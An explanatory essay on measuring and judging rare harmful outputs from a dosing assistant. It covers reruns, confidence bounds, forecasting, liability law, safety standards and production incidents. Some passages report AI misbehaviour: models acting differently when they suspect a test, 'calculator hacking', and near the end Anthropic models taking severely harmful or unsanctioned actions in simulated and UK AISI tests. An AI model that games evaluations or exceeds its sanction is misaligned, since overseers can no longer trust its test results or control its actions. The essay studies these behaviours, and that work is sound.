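Suppose the provider knows that, across all questions, one answer in a million contains a dangerous dose. Two very different assistants could have this rate. In one, every question carries the same one-in-a-million risk. In the other, one question in 200,000 has a 20% chance of a dangerous answer and the rest have none, which also gives an overall rate of one in a million (0.2/200,000 = 0.000001).

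The incident alone does not favor either hypothesis, since a random question had the same chance of a dangerous answer under both. But if the risk is concentrated, the patient must have asked one of the bad questions, because the others never fail. The investigator can therefore tell the hypotheses apart by running the patient's exact prompt 100 times with fresh random numbers.

| | Same risk on every question | 20% on one question in 200,000 |
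| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous answers expected per million questions | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous answers expected in 100 reruns of the patient's prompt | 0.0001 | 20 |
| Chance that all 100 reruns are safe | 0.9999 | 0.0000000002 |
| Dangerous answers expected for 100 other random questions | 0.0001 | 0.0001 (at most) |

If about 20 reruns are dangerous, the risk can't be the same everywhere. If none are, this prompt doesn't have a 20% failure rate. The last row shows why the reruns have to use the patient's own prompt. They must also start from the question, because a rerun from the middle of the reply would keep any mistake already in the text. If the software fixes the seed, the reruns may all repeat one draw, so the investigator has to vary the seed.

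In the tablet case, neither hypothesis is right. With a true rate of 0.02, the investigator would expect about two dangerous answers in 100 reruns. The chance of exactly two is about 27% at that rate, but less than one in ten million under either hypothesis in the table. Estimating the rate from the reruns is better than choosing between the two hypotheses. Two failures in 100 reruns give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%.

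This estimate also limits how common such questions can be. If the overall rate is one in a million and this question fails 2% of the time, at most one question in 20,000 can fail this often. Otherwise these questions alone would push the overall rate above one in a million.

### When every rerun is safe

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 2% of the time, 100 reruns still have a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of all being safe. Failing to reproduce the problem is therefore weak evidence that it is negligible.

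A simple formula gives the highest rate that fits a clean result. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had reported series of operations without a single complication, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

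If 100 reruns all give safe answers, the failure rate is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would give 100 safe answers in a row less than one time in twenty. To lower the limit to one in a million, the investigator would need three million reruns, all with safe answers.

The 3% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. Multiplying it by a million patients gives 30,000 dangerous answers, but if the true rate is one in a million, the expected number is one. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that treating an upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations, and they recommend using whatever else is known about the risk. In the tablet example, the most useful extra information is the probability of "8", if the provider reveals it.

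### From a rate to a number of patients

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If the patient's question is asked a million times, a failure rate of 0.02 leads to about 20,000 dangerous answers, while a rate of one in a million leads to about one.

A model that averages one harmful output a day can still have days with none. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote gives the probability of at least one harmful output a day as about 1, but it is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.63. The footnote's approximation works only when the expected number of harmful outputs is much smaller than 1. Their broader point holds, because the model is almost certain to produce a harmful output within a month. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language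 Models* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour too rare for developers to see in testing will appear once enough people use a model.

An investigator can also estimate the failure rate from incidents. If the assistant has given a million answers and exactly one was dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000, a factor of more than 200.

Suppose a provider claims that one in a million of its assistant's answers is dangerous, and the assistant has given 100,000 answers. If the claim is true, the expected number of dangerous answers is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, so one incident is not much evidence against the claim. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%, so a second incident would be a good reason to doubt it.

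Drug-safety specialists make the same calculation when patients report a possible side effect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating it with up to ten times the observed number of cases, to allow for unreported ones. Complaints to the clinic would also undercount dangerous answers, because a patient who reads "8" comes to harm only about 40% of the time. Even if every injured patient complained, there would be about two and a half dangerous answers for each complaint. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on medicines advises against using voluntary reports to determine how common a side effect is.

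### Cases chosen because they went wrong

An interval for the failure rate calculated from one failure in a million answers is valid only if someone chose those answers without knowing what they contained. Incident investigations usually start with a known failure and then choose which answers to count.

If 100 clinics have assistants that each give 100,000 answers, and the true failure rate is one in a million, about ten clinics will have an incident. If each of those clinics divides its one failure by its 100,000 answers, it will get a rate ten times too high. The other 90 have no incident to investigate, so they don't calculate the rates of zero that would balance the first ten. Pooling the answers from all 100 clinics removes the bias.

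Prompts have the same problem. Let $p$ be the failure rate of a prompt, which varies from one prompt to another. Among prompts that have just led to a failure, the average rate is

$$E[p \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over everything users send. Prompts with high failure rates cause more incidents, so they count for more. If all prompts carry the same risk, the result is just the overall rate. With the concentrated risk in the earlier example, it is 0.2, or 200,000 times the overall rate. Reruns of an incident prompt are therefore good evidence about the next patient who asks the same question, but they can greatly overstate the risk to everyone else.

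The count should also leave out the original answer, since whoever chose the prompt already knew that answer was dangerous. Including it hardly changes the rate with 100 reruns, but with five harmless reruns it raises the rate from zero to 17%.

A provider can make the opposite mistake by concluding from one safe answer that a repair worked. Suppose it changes the model, asks the patient's question once and gets "4". This is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the old model would have given a safe answer 49 times in 50. By the rule of three, the provider needs about 150 reruns without a harmful answer to show at 95% confidence that the new rate is below 0.02.

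Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared prompts chosen because models had failed on them before with ordinary prompts. They used about 1.3 million conversations between ChatGPT users and GPT-5-series models. For the ordinary sample, they took random conversations with an older model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after the newer model's release.

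For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that had previously caused failures predicted it correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts are useful for finding out how a model behaves in difficult cases, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails in use.

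### What repeated sampling has found

Standard safety tests often run each prompt once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how much the result depends on that one sample. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each request 20 times per model (five seeds at each of four temperatures), for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

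Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one verdict. Some of this comes from changing the temperature, but at a fixed temperature of 1.0 the seed alone changed the verdict for 13–24% of requests. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single runs with the majority verdict of all five seeds:

| Temperature | Single run agrees with the majority of five |
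| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% |

The single run is one of the five, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it is.

Part of the variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes gave identical responses for all five seeds but received different verdicts, which accounts for at least 9 of its 81 changed verdicts at that temperature. The choice of classes also affects how often verdicts change. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests had a changed verdict, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counts as refusal.

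Some kinds of request were far more likely than others to be unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed. In the detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and treats this analysis as exploratory, but the results look much more like risk concentrated in certain requests than the same risk on every input.

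However, twenty runs can't reveal much about rare failures. A question with a failure rate of 0.02 has a 67% chance of giving 20 safe answers, so the tablet question would usually have looked stable. Agreement with the majority is also the wrong measure for this question, because a single run gives the majority answer, "4", 97% of the time. Larsen reports that an attacker would typically need only about two attempts, but this figure covers only cases where a model had complied at least once. With 20 responses, the lowest rate that can enter the calculation is one in 20, so requests that succeed one time in a thousand are mostly missing from it.

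Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer outputs by sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open-weight models at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

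With so many samples, a very small error rate in the judging model could produce figures like these. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the model never produced any. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge's error rate was lower than that, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless it made far more of them on Llama's responses. An investigator who finds one failure in thousands of reruns should read that response before counting it.

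All these models are small, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant. The arithmetic of small samples is the same for any model, though.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A provider would rather know about the tablet question before a patient asks it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst of a much larger number of future queries would be. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. This measure is informative even for queries that would almost certainly pass a single run.

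Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. They found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. To find the constants, they fit a straight line to the ten highest results after taking logarithms, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that, in a test of dosing questions, one question in 100 has a failure rate of at least $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-3}$. With ten times as many questions, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 questions would have a failure rate of $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.006, and the worst of 100,000 a rate of about 0.02. The provider could therefore expect a question as bad as the patient's to exist, even if testing had not found one.

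The main tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, and the Claude models tested are now old. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% could mean a true rate of 0.2% or 20%.

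Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it requires no sampling. That probability leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling and counted any response that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts beyond a thousand times the number of queries they had measured, and they assume that future queries resemble the test queries.

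The method also needs accurate failure rates for the worst test questions, and measuring each rate can take thousands of reruns. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Their approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain rerunning, but it requires access to the model's weights.

In earlier work, the randomness came from the inputs instead of the sampler. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used temperature 0, where an input either always leads to the unwanted token or never does. Under this greedy decoding, every rerun of the question about the clinic's second medicine would give "8", the most probable token, and the overall failure rate would depend only on how often people ask about that medicine.

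Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to very small models and looked for output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536. Within that limit, plain sampling nearly always finds no cases, so it can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion. The best methods searched for inputs that lead to the token, then corrected for how rarely those inputs occur.

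Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity avoids this but tends to overestimate. Their proposed method often does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. Their experiments still use models with at most four layers and temperature 0, so this line of work is far from being able to estimate a dosing assistant's failure rate.

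### What reruns can't show

Rerunning the patient's question a hundred times provides no direct evidence about the second medicine, for which the model samples "8" 60% of the time. Testing many different questions helps only if the dangerous ones are among them. If 1% of users ask a kind of question that always fails, a random sample of 100 users' questions will miss it 37% of the time.

The test also has to reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live service. If the clinic's assistant normally looks up the tablet strength in a database, rerunning it without the database may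 give the wrong rate, no matter how many reruns there are.

A model may also behave differently if it classifies a prompt as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias a measured rate in either direction, because the model might behave well if it treats the test as monitored, or badly if it treats the test as a simulation where actions have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical.

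*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares different runs of the same prompts and finds that models refused more often in runs where they wrote that they might be in a test. The suspicion may have caused the refusals, but a random draw that led the model towards caution could also have caused both the suspicion and the refusal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model had said too often that it might be in a test.

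Rerunning a real patient's message is less likely than most tests to make the model suspect it is being tested. The wording comes from someone who wanted an answer, and if each run starts a new conversation, the model can't see the other 99 runs. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulated conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The risk is higher if the investigator writes new questions or simulates the clinic's database, since either can contain clues that a real conversation would not.

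## When is a rare harmful output a defect?

Suppose reruns confirm that the assistant tells one patient in fifty to take eight tablets. Engineers then check the network, the sampler and the servers, and find that all three work as designed. Whether the assistant is defective depends on the definition of a defect, which differs among lawyers, safety engineers and quality inspectors.

### Departure from the intended design

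US courts mostly sort product defects into three kinds, which the American Law Institute set out in 1998: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", as when a truck has one badly fitted bolt. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if nobody was careless.

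To apply this to the "8", a court has to decide whether the product is each reply or the assistant as a whole. If each reply is a product, one in fifty has a manufacturing defect, and the developer's care is no defence. It makes more sense to treat the assistant as the product, because that is what the developer designs and tests. Every patient then used the same product, and its design includes a sampler that picks "8" 2% of the time, so the "8" is not a manufacturing defect.

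Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, describes a further problem in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. Developers usually write an AI safety measure as a goal, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output departs from what they intended, however good the measure is. The makers of an airbag, by contrast, intend it to inflate under certain physical conditions, so an airbag that does so has worked as intended even if the passenger still gets hurt. If the clinic's developer had told the assistant never to exceed the maximum dose, the "8" would be a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable, but a developer who gave no such instruction might escape that liability.

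Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax, because it penalises companies for adding safety measures. The proposed remedy is to compare the product's performance with what consumers expect, since adequately warned consumers don't expect a product to be free of risk. This would remove the tax, but it probably wouldn't help the clinic's developer, because a notice that the assistant can make mistakes wouldn't lead patients to expect a dangerous dose one time in fifty.

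A single bad outcome may also prove very little in court. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial for a man who had won $215,380 after the rear axle of his nearly new Ford pickup came loose in a crash. He said the axle had caused the crash, and Ford said the crash had broken the axle. The court ordered the new trial because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the manufacturer's specifications or planned output. In Texas, a malfunction alone is generally not enough, and the injured person has to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. A patient with only a screenshot of the "8" couldn't do that, and adding the token probabilities would weaken the case under this test, because they would show that the sampler had followed its specification.

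### Too much risk for the use

Under the 1998 definition, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The product doesn't have to deviate from its intended design. Anyone who has tested the question a few hundred times can foresee a harmful output that occurs one time in fifty.

Greedy decoding looks like the obvious alternative, since it would lower the chance of "8" from 0.02 to 0. But a court would have to judge the design for all the questions it answers. For the clinic's second medicine, where the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would raise the chance of a dangerous answer to 1. If a share $f$ of patients ask about the second medicine and the rest ask about the first, greedy decoding is safer only when

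$$f < 0.02\,(1-f) + 0.6f$$

which means $f$ below about 0.048, or one patient in 21. An assistant that looks up the dose in a medicines database would be safer for both questions, so it is a much better candidate for the reasonable alternative.

US courts usually weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. Buiten, who studies product liability from an economic standpoint, lists the factors courts most often consider, including whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product less useful and whether users could protect themselves by being careful. A database lookup costs little and leaves the assistant just as useful. The patient could have read the leaflet, but people use an assistant partly so that they don't have to.

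Describing the problem as one of design also has a practical purpose. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that US courts have begun to treat software as a product when the harm comes from the way it works. They cite a 2022 case in which a Florida court accepted a claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft because the claim concerned the app's design, not ideas or expression in it. A complaint that a company sampled doses at random when it could have looked them up is also about design, whereas a complaint that the assistant gave bad advice sounds like one about expression.

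The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, counts software as a product. It doesn't separate manufacturing defects from design defects. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so, which would matter for a filter that checks doses.

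Under the directive, the injured person has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a valid request, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The company can rebut either presumption. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so it may not help a patient much if the provider never saved the generator states. A dose of twice the limit might count as an obvious malfunction, even though the sentence containing it reads normally.

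Buiten points out that courts will have to decide whether to treat an AI system as defective whenever it causes an accident or to tolerate some failure rate. Some legal scholars have suggested judging a system by its average performance. This makes sense for a self-driving car, because everyone on the road faces roughly similar risks. For the assistant, an average can hide a high failure rate on the patient's question, because the assistant can fail one time in a million overall but 2% of the time on this question.

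### Random or systematic failure

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software systems that keep machinery safe, divides failures into two classes. Lundteigen and Rausand quote its definitions in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation, such as wear. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar.

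The "8" isn't a random failure in the standard's sense, because no part wore out. The standard treats every software failure as systematic. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, this is because software that fails on a certain input will always fail on it. That holds for the patient's question if the noise values count as part of the input. The prompt alone doesn't determine the answer, which is "4" in 97 runs out of 100, but repeating the prompt with the noise that produced the "8" gives "8" every time, as long as the server's arithmetic doesn't change.

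exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* explains that the committee behind the two categories decided to count random failures in failure-rate calculations and leave out systematic ones, on the theory that a change could permanently fix them. Applied to the assistant, this rule would exclude the one failure whose rate is known precisely. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics do apply to software, because even if each input always gives the same result, inputs can arrive at random, and so failures can too. The sampler's noise is one such random input.

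The standard also limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a rarely needed function, the weakest of the four levels allows between one failure in 100 uses and one in 10. The assistant's rate of one in fifty falls inside that band, but this does not show that it meets the standard, because the band concerns the chance that a system is unavailable when needed, and the assistant was available and gave a wrong answer. The assistant is also in constant use, and for functions in constant use the weakest level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If one patient an hour asked this question, the assistant would give a dangerous answer about every 50 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit.

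### Ordinary or special variation

Factories have long had to decide whether a bad result calls for an investigation. According to Quality Magazine's *Defining Variability*, Walter Shewhart of Western Electric divided variation in the early 1920s into that due to chance causes, which are always present in the process, and that due to assignable causes, which appear only intermittently. Quality engineers now usually call these common and special causes.

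A control chart separates the two by showing how far the results of a stable process normally spread. Suppose the clinic checks 1,000 answers to the patient's question each week. With a failure rate of 0.02 it should expect 20 "8"s, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$$

Charts conventionally place their limits three standard deviations from the average, so any weekly count from 7 to 33 would be ordinary. An engineer who looked for a special reason for a count of 27 would probably be wasting time. If the count were 45, something would almost certainly have changed.

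W. Edwards Deming, who developed Shewhart's ideas, warned against reacting to each ordinary result. The Deming Institute describes a demonstration in which someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. If a marble misses by a random distance $e_1$ and the experimenter moves the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction, the next marble lands at $e_2 - e_1$. Correcting for the latest miss each time doubles the variance of the misses. *The Funnel Experiment* calls such changes tampering. A clinic that told the assistant to be brief because of one rambling reply would also be tampering, and would double the rate of "8"s from 0.02 to 0.04.

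The clinic may still need to improve the assistant. A stable process can produce too many bad results, and improving it requires a fundamental change to the process. For the assistant, that could mean retraining the model or looking up doses in a database.

### The same "8" under each test

The table applies the tests to the assistant as built and to a version with a bug that sometimes removes the most probable token, "4", before sampling.

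| Test | Works as built, gives "8" once in fifty | Bug sometimes removes "4" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departure from the software's design | No defect | Defect |
| Departure from the goal of giving safe doses | Defect | Defect |
| Risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced | Defect if the alternative is safer overall | Unclear, since nobody designed the bug |
| Safety that people are entitled to expect | Probably a defect | Defect |
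| IEC 61508 | Systematic failure | Systematic failure |
| Control chart | Common cause | Special cause |

Much of the disagreement comes from the tests' different purposes. Engineers use a control chart to decide whether to look for a recent change, so "common cause" doesn't mean the assistant is safe. Courts use the legal tests to decide who pays. For a company deciding whether to repair an assistant that works as built, the test of a reasonable alternative is the most useful, because it takes into account the rate, the harm and what else the company could have done.

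### Faults that looked like bad luck

Engineers may not know which column of the table applies. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of its Claude models' answers worse. The first complaints arrived in early August, and the company couldn't easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

One fault sent requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Independent draws don't produce that pattern, but at the time it mostly made the reports seem contradictory.

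The other two faults affected the choice of tokens. On 25 August the company deployed a configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault could drop the most probable token. Claude computes its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic's engineers had noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug,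 in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

In the tablet example, dropping "4" would leave "8" and "2" with probabilities of two thirds and one third. At temperature 0, the assistant would print "8" every time. Even so, the bug could be very hard to notice. If it struck one request in 1,000 at temperature 1, the overall chance of "8" would be

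$$0.999 \times 0.02 + 0.001 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.0206$$

Among a million patients, the bug would raise the number who read "8" from 20,000 to about 20,650. Even an operator who knew the normal rate exactly would need more than 400,000 answers before the increase exceeded three standard deviations. The chance that the bug caused any single "8" would be only about 3%.

The bug is much easier to detect on questions that the model normally gets right. If "8" usually has a probability of one in a million and "2" half that, the same bug makes "8" about 670 times as likely. Engineers looking for a broken sampler should therefore test easy questions, where ordinary sampling produces almost no errors.

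Complaints became more frequent in late August and persisted, which led Anthropic to investigate. They jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect this to the traffic change made that day. Anthropic's own tests were too noisy and had missed the problem, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

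The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on more than the prompt. The same request could work once and fail the next time. The result also changed with unrelated calculations before or after the faulty step and with whether debugging tools were on, so examining the bug could make it disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, where it removed the change as a precaution. That was sensible, since failing to reproduce such a bug is weak evidence that it isn't there.

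InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known correct result. Hearn has a point, because the question of which tokens are most probable has exactly one right answer, and checking it requires no statistics. But a unit test runs the code in isolation, and this bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding calculations, so a test could easily have passed while the live service was failing.

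### When the output is nonsense

An earlier fault at OpenAI was much easier to recognise. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce incoherent text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a bug introduced by a change meant to improve the service. With certain configurations of graphics processors, the routines that run the model gave incorrect results, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers, which stood for the wrong tokens. OpenAI announced at 11:40 pm that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. The service was working normally by the next morning.

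The fault was obvious even without a failure rate, because a working model almost never writes pages of gibberish. A similar fault that only turned "4" into "8" would have left a fluent, normal-looking sentence. The easiest faults to spot are therefore often not the most dangerous, and a normal-looking reply is no evidence that the system worked correctly.

### Is there a root cause, or only a rate?

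Some engineers think it is wrong to look for a fault behind a single sampled output. Pan, in *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, compares this search to asking why a coin came up tails. Pan imagines an assistant that wrongly tells a customer that the company has approved a refund. When engineers replay the recorded inputs, the assistant gets it right nine times in ten. Their incident form has a box for the root cause. They could truthfully write that the model sampled a bad token, but that wouldn't suggest a repair or give anyone a task.

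Pan recommends explaining why the output's probability was so high, instead of explaining the single output. In the refund case, the customer's record was ambiguous, the instructions didn't prohibit the assistant from approving refunds, and one software tool returned its result before another. The approach draws on older work about accidents. Richard Cook argued that failures in complex systems have several contributors and no isolated cause, and John Allspaw suggested asking how an event became possible instead of why it happened. Pan thinks a good incident report would state that the team had reduced the rate of false approvals for ambiguous records from an estimated 4% to 0.3%.

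This is good advice for an assistant that works as designed. It also suits reruns, which measure rates. But Pan also says these systems have "no bugs in the classical sense — only rates". The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI disprove that. A compiler bug that drops the most probable token is a classical bug, and removing it fixes the problem completely. A team that had accepted a few strange outputs as the normal rate might never have found it.

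The comparison with a coin is also misleading because someone chooses the settings that affect a token's probability, such as the temperature and the top-p threshold. A top-p threshold of 0.999 allows the token "8", which a threshold of 0.95 would have excluded. A loose threshold is reasonable for a story or an email, where an unlikely word can be a good one. Using it for the number in a dosing answer is also a choice, even if nobody thought about it. The box on the form could read "The assistant sampled the dose from the full list of tokens", which would suggest a fix and indicate who could make it.

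This is worth fixing even though it isn't the only cause. Pan could fairly call it a contributing condition rather than a root cause, because the model also had to give "8" a probability of 0.02. A stricter threshold also wouldn't help with the second medicine, where "8" is the most probable token.

### A case with no single root cause

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents reports that an internal research model stopped in 5.5% of reruns. The assessment also covers replays of an earlier stretch in which the model had considered whether its surroundings were real. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of these replays. This mistake was therefore typical of the model, which later stopped only by luck.

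The company also built a simulated exercise and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another model adjusted the scenario to bring out bad behaviour. A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36%) of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. None of these failures was rare, so unlucky sampling is a poor explanation for them.

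Anthropic found conditions that changed the rate, even though it found no single root cause, which might seem to support Pan. When researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none when there was no reminder.

The company also identified one of its own decisions as a probable contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't finish and one without. Employees found the version trained without them more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between training runs, so the company released it. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, training with a wider set of such tasks produced an average biased-reasoning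 score of about 2.8 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

This is close to the legal idea of a design defect, since a safer alternative existed and the company chose the other version. It is less clear whether the alternative was reasonable at the time, because the company had little evidence that the extra tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier.

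### How to show that a repair worked

Suppose a developer repairs the assistant and wants to claim that its failure rate on a question fell from 4% to below 0.3%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the new rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 runs with no failures.

A much smaller test can show that the rate has fallen. At the old rate of 4%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be only 1.7%, so they are good evidence of an improvement. But they are also compatible with any rate up to about 3%, ten times the rate the developer claims.

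Even a good repair can fail the larger test. If the true rate is now 0.1%, well below the target, 1,000 runs still have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. The developer can allow for this by deciding in advance to do more runs, since one failure in about 1,600 runs, or two in about 2,100, also supports "below 0.3%". But the developer must not keep repeating the 1,000-run test until it passes. If the true rate is exactly 0.3%, allowing three attempts raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to 14%.

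Three failures in 1,000 runs give an estimated failure rate of 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, so the result doesn't show that the true rate is below 0.3%. Pan's example would be more informative if it gave the number of runs behind each figure.

The runs before and after the repair must use the same kinds of questions and the same definition of failure. Otherwise, the failure rate can fall even if the repair did nothing. The runs should also go through the live service, with its usual hardware and traffic. A thousand clean runs on a quiet test machine would not rule out a compiler bug that appears only at certain batch sizes. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on its production systems for similar reasons.

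A repair can also make the dangerous token impossible instead of rare. With a top-p threshold of 0.95, the assistant can't print "8" in answer to the patient's question, and the developer can confirm this from the probabilities and the code without running the assistant a thousand times. This still depends on the sampler ranking the tokens correctly. If a bug removes "4" before the cut, "8" becomes the most probable token left, and top-p sampling keeps it.
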